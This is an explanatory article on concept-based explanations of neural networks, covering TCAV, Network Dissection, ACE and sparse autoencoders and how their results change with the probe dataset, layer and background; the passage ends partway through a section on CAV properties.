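# Concept-based explanations of neural networks, their dependence on context, and models that are interpretable by design

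## Two ways to explain a neural network

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "zebra", through a very large number of simple calculations. Its developers choose the data and the training procedure, but training sets the numbers used in those calculations, and nobody can tell why the network chose a label by reading millions of such numbers. Interpretability research tries to explain the network's outputs. One branch, concept-based explanation, does this in terms people already use. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of wheels, whose presence may help explain why a network classifies an image as a vehicle.

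Some researchers explain a finished neural network by applying a separate procedure to it, while others build a model so that a person can read the reasons for its output from the computation itself. The choice matters most where a wrong output can do serious harm, as in the bail, parole and medical decisions that Cynthia Rudin discusses in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018).

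### Inside an image classifier

Suppose a network sorts photographs of animals by species. It receives each photograph as a long list of numbers that record the colour and brightness of each pixel. The network processes this list in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights set during training, adds the results, applies a simple rule such as replacing negative sums with zero, and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers a layer produces for a photograph are that layer's activations. The last layer produces one score per species, and the network labels the photograph with the species that scores highest.

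A network's activations represent different features at different depths. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that researchers who visualised the filters of AlexNet, an early image network, found edges in the first layers and increasingly complex patterns in deeper ones. Explaining a network from its activations therefore requires choosing a layer. Kůr and colleagues split the network at the chosen layer and write it as *f*(*x*) = *g*(*h*(*x*)), where *h* turns the photograph *x* into that layer's activations and *g* turns those activations into scores.

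A gradient measures how sensitive a score is to small changes in its inputs. For example, the score 3*a* − 2*b* has the gradient (3, −2), because raising *a* by 0.01 raises the score by 0.03 and raising *b* by 0.01 lowers it by 0.02. The gradient of the zebra score has one entry for every number in the photograph, but unlike in the example, these entries differ from one photograph to the next. Colouring each pixel by the size of its entry produces a heat map, also called a saliency map. Researchers can also compute the gradient for the activations of a layer inside the network instead of the pixels.

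A concept can be matched to a direction in the space of a layer's activations. If a layer produced only three numbers, each photograph would correspond to a point in ordinary three-dimensional space, with the activations as its coordinates. Real layers produce hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the geometry works the same way. A direction specifies how to move a point. For example, (0.8, 0, 0.6) means adding to the first and third activations in the ratio four to three and leaving the second alone. If photographs of striped things lie further along some direction than other photographs do, that direction can represent "striped" in that layer. TCAV, a widely used method of concept-based explanation, is based on this idea. Researchers prefer directions to single activations because, as Barez and colleagues explain, a single unit often responds strongly to several things that seem unrelated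 to a person.

### From heat maps to named concepts

A heat map is a local explanation, which means it explains one output, such as the label the network gave to one photograph. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour more widely, such as what raises the zebra score across all photographs of zebras. Building a global explanation from local ones is laborious. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) imagine heat maps for two photographs of cats, with the ears brighter in one than in the other. To find out whether ears matter to the label "cat" in general, someone would have to go through the photographs one at a time, and local explanations of two pictures in the same class can contradict each other.

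Another weakness of heat maps is that people seldom reason about pixels. A map marks a region but doesn't show what the network does with it. Rudin prints two maps for one photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures with captions printed on them, so that a network could classify by either the picture or the caption, then removed the captions to check which it relied on. Fifty people studied heat maps of these networks and correctly identified which of the two mattered more 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

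Researchers therefore turned to concepts, which are properties or ideas that a person can recognise and name. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) lists requirements for a concept that a pixel does not meet. A concept should mean something on its own, and roughly the same thing to different people. Its examples should resemble one another, and the class should depend on it. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of pixels but still uses heat maps, which show where each concept appears in the image and how it contributes to the prediction.

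Barez and colleagues use the word "concept" more broadly, to mean any reusable unit of information identifiable across different contexts, whether or not people have a name for it. A network may well rely on units that have no name, and an explanation limited to named concepts will miss them.

### After training or by design

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied to a trained model. Heat maps are post-hoc explanations, and so is a direction for "striped" that a researcher finds in a trained classifier. The procedure does not change the model and usually requires little of it, for example only that its gradients can be computed.

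An inherently interpretable model, or a model that is interpretable by design, is built so that a person can read the reasons for its output from the computation that produces it. The simplest case is a short sum, such as a zebra score equal to twice the amount of striping, plus the number of hooves, minus three times the number of feathers. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, give three reasons why anyone can follow such a formula: its inputs are observable, each weight gives the size and sign of a contribution, and the contributions add up. The whole formula is a global explanation and the contributions for one photograph are a local one, so the distinction between post-hoc and by-design is separate from the distinction between local and global.

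Few useful models are that simple. Rudin doubts that a single definition of interpretability could fit every field, and describes a spectrum from fully transparent models to models with one or two light constraints, such as a score that must not fall when a certain input rises. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) likewise treats interpretability as something the modeller chooses, and that choice limits the range of patterns the model can express.

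Both kinds of explanation can use concepts. A researcher can analyze a trained network by searching it for a concept such as "striped", or can build a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named concepts and then uses them to predict its answer.

### Three complaints

A context-specific explanation depends on the particular images, texts, layer or task used to compute it. This differs from a local explanation, which covers only a single output. "Stripes matter to the zebra label" sounds global but may hold only for the photographs the analyst used. The problem also affects language models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of the language model BERT in which people gave the same directions very different meanings depending on which collection of texts their examples came from.

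Critics of explanations often run three complaints together, and each calls for different evidence.

One problem is that the explanation changes with the setting. An analyst tests the animal classifier on zebras in open grassland and gets the explanation "stripes". A colleague repeats the procedure on the same network with zebras at a water hole and gets "water". This is a failure of stability, but both explanations may be correct, since the network may rely on stripes in the first set of photographs and on water in the second. Much of the technical literature tests stability more narrowly, by changing only the input, and only slightly. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026), for instance, adds small random noise to an input many times and measures how much the explanation changes. An explanation can pass that test easily and still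 change when the whole set of photographs is replaced.

Another complaint is that the explanation misreports the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model uses to reach its output. A tool could outline the largest animal in any photograph and present the outline as the reason for the label. The outline would stay the same if someone added noise to the photograph or connected the tool to a different network. If the classifier recognises zebras by the grass behind them, this explanation is stable but false. Stripes are an excellent reason to call an animal a zebra, but "stripes" would also be an unfaithful explanation of this classifier. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns against confusing the model's reasons with correct reasons.

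At least one real method behaves much like the outlining tool. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the trained weights of image networks with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputed the heat maps at each step. If a map depends on what the network has learned, it should change as the trained weights are replaced. Maps from plain gradients did change. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, stayed the same however many layers were randomized, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of tasks confounded the experiments and may have produced some of the conclusions. Their objection affects how severely to judge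 particular methods, but stability still doesn't prove that a map is faithful to the network.

The remaining complaint is that people learn little from the explanation. Suppose a tool lists 3,000 named concepts for every photograph, each with its exact weight, and the list is correct and the same every time. Someone could study these lists for an afternoon and still be unable to predict how the network will label a zebra standing in snow. *Interpreto* (2025), which presents a software library for explaining language models, suggests that a successful explanation would let users predict which concepts an input will activate, and what the model will output when those concepts are active. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, call this concern orthogonal to faithfulness, meaning that whether an explanation is faithful doesn't determine whether people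 can learn from it, or the reverse.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used nearly the same three tests in 2018, under the names explicitness, faithfulness and stability. It is debatable how closely the results of these tests are related. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that a robust interpretation should help researchers find a faithful one. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) treats robustness and faithfulness as goals that researchers may have to balance. If a network gives two similar photographs very different scores, and for different reasons, the explanation has to change between them to be faithful to both. Stability is therefore better treated as evidence of faithfulness than as a substitute for it. This is also a reason to distrust scores that combine the two. The 2026 auditing framework measures robustness and fidelity separately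 but then adds them into a weighted "Trust Score". With equal weights, an explanation that scores 0.9 for robustness and 0.3 for fidelity gets 0.6, and so does one with the scores reversed.

### The dispute

Defenders of post-hoc explanation believe that researchers can explain a network that wasn't designed to be explained, though this may be hard, and that such general-purpose networks will suit more uses than constrained ones. Post-hoc methods also avoid the need to replace an accurate existing model, which Kim and colleagues note is expensive. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola prefer to build the explanation into the model, but even they grant that post-hoc explanation may be the only option for a model that is already trained.

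On the other side, Rudin argues that a separate explanation can never match a complicated model everywhere, so high-stakes decisions call for models that provide their own explanations. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the milder claim that post-hoc methods can succeed in principle, but that ordinary training doesn't guarantee they will, because it aims only at good predictions.

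Madsen and colleagues find few success stories for either approach. Post-hoc methods have repeatedly looked promising until someone tested them, and models meant to be interpretable by design are often only partly interpretable. Their example is attention, a component of many language models that computes a weighted sum. The weights are easy to read, and researchers took them to show how much each word mattered. But in those models, an earlier part of the network that was not interpretable could already have mixed information from different words. Explanations built into a model can fail just as those added afterwards can, so both have to pass the same three tests of stability, faithfulness and understanding.

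## How a concept explanation is made

To explain a trained network in terms of concepts such as stripes or wheels, a researcher has to connect those concepts with the activations in the network's layers, usually with a set of labelled examples called a probe dataset. This dataset is typically separate from the network's training data. Network Dissection, an early method, uses a probe dataset to name individual units. TCAV uses one to find a direction for a concept, then measures how sensitive the class score is to changes in that direction. Automatic methods group or decompose the activations before naming the concepts.

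### Naming single units

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compared individual units of image networks with concepts that people had already labelled. These networks are convolutional, so each unit applies the same small filter at every position in a photograph and produces a grid of activations. The values are high wherever the photograph contains something the unit responds to.

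The labels came from Broden, a dataset that Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing ones. It covers 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, objects, parts of objects and scenes. Most of its labels apply to exact pixels, and one pixel can have several, such as "cat", "leg" and "black". The method treats each unit as follows:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's grid of activations.
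2. Find the threshold that only the highest 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, counted over the whole dataset.
3. Enlarge each grid to the size of the labelled image and mark the pixels above the threshold. These pixels are the unit's active region.
4. Measure how well the active regions overlap with the regions labelled with each concept.

The overlap score is called intersection over union. For unit *k* and concept *c*, with *M* as the active region in image *x* and *L* as the labelled region, it is

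IoU(*k*, *c*) = Σ |*M*ₖ(*x*) ∩ *L*c(*x*)| / Σ |*M*ₖ(*x*) ∪ *L*c(*x*)|

The sums include only images that have labels in the concept's category. Suppose a unit's active regions cover 100 pixels in total, the label "wheel" covers 150, and 50 pixels belong to both. Together the two regions cover 200 pixels, so the score is 50/200, or 0.25.

The unit takes the name of its highest-scoring concept if the score is above 0.04. This threshold is low enough that an active region and a labelled region of 100 pixels each need to share only 8 pixels, because 8/192 is about 0.042. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of named units but leave the ranking of the networks stable.

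People also judged the names. Raters saw 15 images with a unit's most active patches highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of the patches. In the last convolutional layer of a version of AlexNet trained to recognise places, they accepted 71% of the method's names, compared with 91% of names written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. These percentages cover only the units that raters had already found interpretable, which were 194 out of 256 in the last layer.

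In another experiment, Bau and colleagues tested whether single units are special. They applied a random rotation to the 256 activations of that last layer, which replaces each activation with a blend of all of them. A network that reverses the rotation in its next step gives exactly the same outputs as before, yet the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. A random direction is thus much less likely than a single unit to correspond to a named concept, so anyone who wants to use directions needs a way to find those that match concepts.

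### Finding a direction for a concept

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) uses examples to find the direction. To test whether stripes matter to the label "zebra", an analyst collects photographs of striped things and a second set of random photographs. Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures per concept in one experiment, while *TCAV Image*, a tutorial for the Captum software library, uses 120 per texture. The analyst runs both sets through the network up to the chosen layer and records the activations there, so that each photograph becomes a point in that layer's space.

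Next, the analyst fits a linear classifier to separate the two groups of points. Fitting sets a list of weights *w* and a number *b* so that, as far as possible, *w* · *a* + *b* is positive when the activations *a* come from a striped photograph and negative when they come from a random one. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The points where *w* · *a* + *b* equals zero form a flat boundary between the groups. The vector *w* is normal (perpendicular) to this boundary and points towards the striped side. Scaled to length one, it is the concept activation vector, or CAV.

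The separation is rarely perfect. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, put the usual accuracy of these classifiers at 80–95%. An accuracy near 50% on photographs not used in the fitting would mean the analyst had found no usable direction for the concept. A simpler way to find the direction is to subtract the average activations of the random photographs from those of the concept photographs. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, recommend this method for producing stable vectors and cite an average speed-up of about 46 times.

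So far the network's output has played no part. A CAV marks where striped photographs lie in a layer, and the zebra score might not depend on that direction at all. TCAV therefore calculates how the score would change if the activations of a zebra photograph moved a tiny step along the CAV. With the network split into *h* and *g* at the chosen layer, as before, *g*ₖ for the score that *g* gives class *k*, and *v* for the CAV, this rate of change is

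*S*(*x*) = ∇*g*ₖ(*h*(*x*)) · *v*

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, here with one entry for each activation in the layer. Mathematicians call *S*(*x*) a directional derivative. If it is positive, a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score for that photograph. The TCAV score is the share of photographs in the class for which this is true:

TCAV = (number of images in class *k* with *S*(*x*) > 0) / (number of images in class *k*)

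A score near 1 means the concept pushes almost every zebra photograph towards the label "zebra", and a score near 0 usually means it pushes them away.

### A worked example

Suppose a layer has only two activations and the CAV for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8). The analyst calculates the gradient of the zebra score for each of five zebra photographs. For the second photograph, the gradient is (0.5, 0.5), so its dot product with the CAV is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7. The last column repeats the calculation for another concept, whose CAV is (0.8, −0.6).

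| Photograph | Gradient | Product with (0.6, 0.8) | Product with (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 3 | (−1, 0.2) | −0.44 | −0.92 |
| 4 | (0, 2) | 1.60 | −1.20 |
| 5 | (0.1, −0.05) | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| TCAV score | | 4/5 = 0.8 | 3/5 = 0.6 |

Only the signs of the products affect the score. Photograph 5 counts as much towards the 0.8 as photograph 4, although its product is 80 times smaller. If the product for photograph 3 were −44 instead of −0.44, the score would still be 0.8.

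This makes the second CAV's score of 0.6 misleading. The five products average −0.22, so a step in that direction lowers the zebra score on average, even though 0.6 would be read as the concept slightly favouring "zebra". Kim and colleagues knew that their score depends only on signs, and they note that other measures could take size into account.

Small products also make the score sensitive to the choice of random photographs. If a different set had turned the first CAV by 11 degrees, to about (0.44, 0.90), the product for photograph 5 would have become slightly negative and the score would have dropped from 0.8 to 0.6.

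### Testing against chance

A linear classifier will produce a vector from any two sets of photographs, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, each time with a new batch of random photographs. They use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, and discard the concept if it doesn't. In one layer of the image network GoogLeNet, this test led them to discard "dotted" as a concept for zebras, even though its score was high.

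Nicolson and colleagues use a variant that compares the concept with random directions. They fit 30 CAVs for the concept and others to separate one random set from another. The concept passes if the two groups' average scores differ with a p-value below 0.01. The random CAVs usually average close to 0.5, so 0.5 serves as the neutral point.

Either test guards against a direction that arose by chance, but not against a biased choice of concept photographs, because every run uses the same ones. A significant result can also be small, since with 500 runs even an average score slightly above 0.5 can pass.

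Researchers disagree about how many random photographs an analyst needs. Wenkmann and Garreau proved, under mild assumptions, that the variance of a CAV shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random examples, and their experiments on images, tables and text support this. The variance of the TCAV score, however, often falls at first and then levels off. They attribute this to photographs like number 5 above, whose products are so close to zero that tiny changes in the CAV flip their signs. They advise splitting the random examples into many modest-sized sets, computing a score with each and averaging the scores.

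In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) reject that advice. They argue that splitting the examples makes each CAV noisier and draws the average score towards 0.5. They propose using all the examples for a single CAV and replacing the yes-or-no count with a graded one, in which a product near zero counts as about one half. Their formula averages Φ(α*S*(*x*)), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and α sets how steeply it rises. With α = 1, the two concepts in the worked example score 0.65 and 0.43, so the second correctly falls below the neutral point.

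The version they recommend doesn't fix α. It divides each product by the amount that product would typically vary if the analyst drew new examples, so each graded count becomes the probability that the true product is positive. This makes the score steadier, but it still doesn't measure how strongly a concept affects the class, because with enough examples, products of 0.02 and 1.6 would both count as nearly 1 again.

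### What the original experiments found

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two widely used image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. Many of the results were unsurprising, such as the importance of red for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. Others revealed unintended associations. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and the results for ping-pong balls confirmed an earlier finding that linked them with a particular race. For dumbbells, the concept "arms" mattered more than the other concepts tested. Earlier researchers had generated images to show what the network responds to as a dumbbell, and the images included an arm holding it.

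They also checked whether the CAVs matched their names. In one check, they sorted photographs by how closely their activations aligned with a CAV. When they sorted pictures of stripes using a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, perhaps because the pictures of CEOs contained suits and ties. This is reassuring about the method, but it also shows that a CAV captures whatever its example pictures have in common.

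In the most direct test, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on captioned pictures, varying how often the captions were wrong. All four classified cabs mainly by the picture, and TCAV gave the picture a high score in each. For cucumbers, the networks trained with less reliable captions relied more on the picture, and their TCAV scores for the picture were higher. The comparison with heat maps was uneven, because the researchers checked TCAV scores directly against the networks' accuracy without captions but judged heat maps by how well people could read them.

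The medical example concerned diabetic retinopathy, a treatable eye disease that can cause blindness. The network graded photographs of the retina from level 0, no disease, to level 4, the most severe. Doctors grade the disease by signs such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, called microaneurysms, and scars from laser treatment. For level 4, TCAV gave high scores to the signs that doctors use and a low score to an irrelevant one. For level 1, it gave a relatively high score to a type of aneurysm that indicates a higher level. This fits the network's errors, since it often graded level 1 cases as level 2, and the doctor advising the researchers said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight. Too much weight on the sign plausibly explains the errors, but this explanation rests on one expert's reading, and the researchers did not change the model to see whether the errors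 would stop.

### Discovering concepts without labels

TCAV can test only the concepts that an analyst thinks of. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* introduced ACE, a method that finds candidate concepts in photographs of a single class without concept labels. About 50 photographs were enough.

ACE first cuts each photograph into patches of neighbouring, similar pixels. It does this three times, producing 15, 50 and 80 patches, so that the patches include whole objects, parts and textures. It then enlarges each patch to the size of a full photograph, runs it through the network and records the activations at one layer. Patches with similar activations should look alike to a person.

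ACE then sorts the patches into groups using a standard procedure called k-means. K-means starts with a number of centres in the space of activations, assigns each patch to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its patches, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. ACE discards patches far from their centre and treats each remaining group as a concept. It then calculates a TCAV score for each group, using the group's patches as the concept examples, and ranks the groups by score.

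For police vans, the lettering "Police" ranked as important, but the asphalt under the van did not. For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. The researchers checked 50 of the training photographs and found a jersey in 48. Results like this justify searching for concepts automatically, because few analysts would have thought to test jerseys.

ACE's groups made sense to people. When thirty participants picked the odd one out from sets of six images, they were right 99% of the time for ACE's groups and 97% for hand-labelled concepts. People agreed less on what to call the groups. When participants described a group in one word, 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym.

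Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, point out that a person still has to label the concepts that such methods find. ACE also discards rare features before anyone can label them, even ones that strongly affected how the network classified a photograph. For example, it drops a patch of grass that appears in only one photograph of a police van.

### Finding features with a sparse autoencoder

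K-means puts each patch in exactly one group. But a network's activations for a photograph of a zebra in grass may represent stripes, legs and grass at once, so a method that can combine several features fits better. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that does this. Researchers train it on the original network's activations and leave the original network unchanged. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) emphasises that the activations need no labels.

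An SAE has two steps, which *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) sets out in general form. In a common version, the encoder turns the activations *a* into a longer list of feature values *z*, and the decoder uses *z* to rebuild an approximation *â* of the original activations:

*z* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*a* + *b*ₑ)

*â* = *W*d*z* + *b*d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrices *W* and the lists *b* contain numbers set by training. Each column of *W*d is a direction in the space of activations, just as a CAV is, and the decoder adds these directions together in the amounts given by *z*. Training minimises the error in the rebuilt activations plus a penalty on the size of the feature values:

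loss = reconstruction error + λ × average of |*z*|

The number λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. For example, suppose the activations are (1.2, 1.6) and the decoder has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activations exactly with 1.2 of the first direction and 1.6 of the second, or with 2 of the third alone. The feature values add up to 2.8 in the first case and 2 in the second, so using one feature instead of two lowers the penalty. Over many examples, the penalty leads to features that are inactive for most inputs.

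*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used an SAE to expand 768 activations from each image patch into 8,192 features. On images not used in training, the features accounted for 99.78% of the variation in the activations. This percentage measures how much information the features preserve, which doesn't guarantee that a person can understand them.

The features come without names, so to find out what one stands for, researchers collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they have in common. An SAE can have more than 100,000 features, too many for people to inspect, so researchers commonly give the inputs to a language model and ask it for the shared concept, as *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes. *Position* (2025) calls a feature interpretable only if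 its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept, and training does not guarantee this.

SAEs first became widely used on language models. Researchers later applied them to image networks and recovered object parts, textures and other attributes, according to *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026). In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), SAEs matched labelled visual concepts better than k-means, a simpler decomposition, on almost all measures.

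### Choices left to the user

Each of these methods needs more than the trained network. A TCAV user chooses the concept examples, the negative examples, the layer and the list of concepts, and each choice affects what the result means.

The examples define the concept. If every striped photograph shows an animal, the CAV may stand for "striped animal", and a high score for zebras would be weak evidence that stripes themselves matter to the network. Varied examples reduce this risk, but analysts can vary only the properties they think of.

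The negatives matter as much, because the classifier finds whatever separates the two sets. They are usually random photographs. Kim and colleagues also used related concepts as negatives, such as dotted and meshed textures for stripes, to get a direction for what distinguishes stripes from similar patterns. Choosing negatives can be hard for medical images. Nicolson and colleagues studied a network that detects the skin cancer melanoma, and found that random negatives gave CAVs for the medical signs with accuracies of only 50–65%. Using photographs that experts had labelled as lacking the sign raised the accuracy to 60–75%, but the CAVs for opposite signs then often resembled each other. The researchers concluded that neither set of CAVs could be trusted.

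The explanation also depends on the choice of layer. Kim and colleagues could separate colours accurately throughout a network, while their accuracy for objects rose in later layers. Nicolson and colleagues prefer later layers but advise against a layer followed only by a weighted sum. At such a layer, the gradient is the same for every photograph, so all the products have the same sign and the score can only be 0 or 1. They recommend testing several layers because different layers can give conflicting scores.

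The list of concepts limits what an explanation can contain. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) observe in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* that researchers have chosen probe datasets almost entirely by which ones have concept labels, even though different datasets can produce very different explanations of the same network. Bau and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in Network Dissection, where a unit that responds to a recognisable concept scores poorly if Broden has no label for it. ACE and SAEs don't need a list, but their users have to choose a layer, a set of inputs and the number of groups or features, and a person or an automated method still has to name those groups or features.

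## How explanations change with the images, texts and layers used

When researchers changed the examples or the layer used for a concept explanation but kept the network the same, the explanation often changed a great deal. Some of these changes expose a fault in the method, but others may be correct, because a network can behave differently on different inputs.

### Swapping the probe dataset

Ramaswamy and colleagues used two probe datasets to explain the same network, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as bedroom or cornfield. The datasets were ADE20k, with 19,733 images, and Pascal, with 10,103. Both are parts of Broden and have labels for objects and their parts.

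The first experiment used a simple method that predicts the network's output from a weighted sum of the concepts labelled in each image. For "hockey arena", the concepts with the largest weights were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. For "cornfield", they were field, plant, sky and streetlight with ADE20k, and tyre, sky, dog, water and signboard with Pascal.

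Network Dissection was just as unstable. In the layer before the output, 123 units scored above the method's threshold of 0.04 with both datasets, so the method gave each of them two names. The two names were very different for 69 of these units, according to the appendix, which lists every unit (the number in the main text is 60). Unit 239, for example, was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

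Both names could be right if a unit responds to two unrelated things, but the researchers found that only 7 of the 69 units responded strongly to both of their concepts. Some of the other conflicts arise because the threshold is low. Unit 257 was named "tent" with a score of 0.042, although it scored 0.279 for "bus" with Pascal. A stricter threshold would remove the name "tent" but not every conflict, since unit 446 scored 0.193 for "pool table" and 0.086 for "television".

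For TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted a CAV for each of 32 concepts in each dataset and compared each concept's two CAVs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. The average was 0.078. The layer has 512 units, and two random directions in a space that size typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, so the paired CAVs were only a little more alike than random ones. The table shows five of the concepts. AUC is the chance, in per cent, that a picture with the concept scores higher than a picture without it.

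| Concept | Cosine similarity | AUC, ADE20k | AUC, Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 0.267 | 96.6 | 93.0 |
| Box | 0.086 | 83.0 | 80.1 |
| Pole | 0.059 | 89.0 | 79.3 |
| Bag | 0.006 | 79.4 | 75.4 |
| Rock | −0.024 | 92.6 | 82.8 |

The CAVs for "rock" trained on Pascal and ADE20k each detect rocks well in their own dataset, but they point in unrelated directions. In 512 dimensions, many boundaries can separate the same two groups of points, and differences between the datasets can affect which one a classifier finds. For example, dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room visible, while ADE20k's show the whole room. The comparison covers only the vectors, and the two datasets could still give similar TCAV scores, because those depend only on the signs of the directional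 derivatives.

Ramaswamy and colleagues advise analysts to choose a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data, and offer a way to measure the resemblance. They replaced the network's last layer with a new one, trained on the probe images to reproduce the network's original predictions. The new layer matched 75.7% of the predictions with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. They treat these figures as upper limits on how much of the network each dataset can explain, because an explanation limited to labelled concepts has less information than the new layer. The figure was 89.3% for a bird classifier and test images from the same source as its training images.

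The researchers admit that the advice is hard to follow because few large datasets have concept labels. They tested Network Dissection and TCAV on only one network, so the figure of 69 in 123 may not hold for other networks.

### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" assumes that the network can recognise toilets, and presumably more easily than it can recognise bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested this assumption by training linear classifiers to predict each concept from the activations of a standard image network. They scored concepts and classes by normalised average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks the right images first and adjusts for how common each label is.

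The median score was 7.6% for the Broden concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. In a bird dataset, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species.

Explanations might still use only the easier concepts, so the researchers examined ten randomly chosen scene classes. For each class, they took the five concepts with the largest weights from a method that expresses a prediction as a sum of concept directions and a remainder. Every class had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the class itself. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, and all five of its concepts scored lower: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%).

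They conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easy to learn. They consider this necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation.

The comparison somewhat favours the classes, because the scene network learned them from a large training set, whereas some concept classifiers had little more than ten positive examples. A low score for "screen door" may therefore reflect a shortage of examples rather than anything missing from the network. Even so, an analyst who can't fit a good classifier for a concept has little reason to believe that the resulting direction represents that concept.

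### Backgrounds, random samples and altered pictures

A picture of a concept nearly always also contains something else. Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025), in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, measured how much the background matters. They used Net2Vec, a method related to TCAV that applies a linear classifier at each position in a picture to produce an outline of the concept. They cut objects out of photographs, pasted them onto new backgrounds and measured how well the predicted outline overlapped the true one. The study covered more than 50 concepts and seven networks.

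Machinery in the background reduced the overlap for nearly every concept. Compared with arbitrary backgrounds, machinery lowered the overlap by 37.9% for boats and 32.5% for trains, while open land raised it by 21.1% for boats and 16.6% for trains. Other effects were specific to one concept, such as an 8.4% increase for cats indoors and a 16.5% decrease for potted plants in gardens.

The researchers warn that a bias of this kind could hide a failure to detect animals on roads, but their Net2Vec results only modestly support this concern. With road backgrounds, the overlap fell by 2.2% for elephants and 0.1% for horses, and rose by 1.2% for sheep. It fell by 9.7% for street signs, even though they belong on roads.

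Schwalbe and colleagues also try to find out where a bias comes from by refitting the concept direction on pictures with randomised backgrounds. If the bias disappears, it came from the concept pictures, and if it remains, it may lie in the network's representation. Randomising the backgrounds changed the directions considerably and removed at least part of the bias. Even one round of replacement backgrounds gave useful results, so the remedy takes little work if the pictures come with object outlines.

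TCAV scores also vary with the random pictures used as negatives. Wenkmann and Garreau point out that a score may be 0.7 in one run and 0.5, the neutral value, in the next, although only the random sample has changed. They advise averaging several independent runs. Averaging *s* runs divides the variance by *s*, so four runs halve the typical error. An analyst who needs the direction itself, for example to steer a model's output, is better off using as many random examples as possible in one run.

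Brown and Kvinge (2023), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, showed that someone can also alter an explanation on purpose by making small changes to the concept images. This matters most in an audit, where whoever supplies the images may have an interest in the result. One defence is to fit CAVs to slightly perturbed concept examples, which made the vectors more stable in earlier work cited by Wenkmann and Garreau.

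### Layers, related concepts and position

Nicolson and colleagues define three properties of CAVs that can mislead an analyst, and give a test for each. They created Elements, a collection of artificial images containing shapes of various colours, textures and positions. They chose the classes themselves, such as "striped triangles", so they knew which concepts an accurate network had to use.

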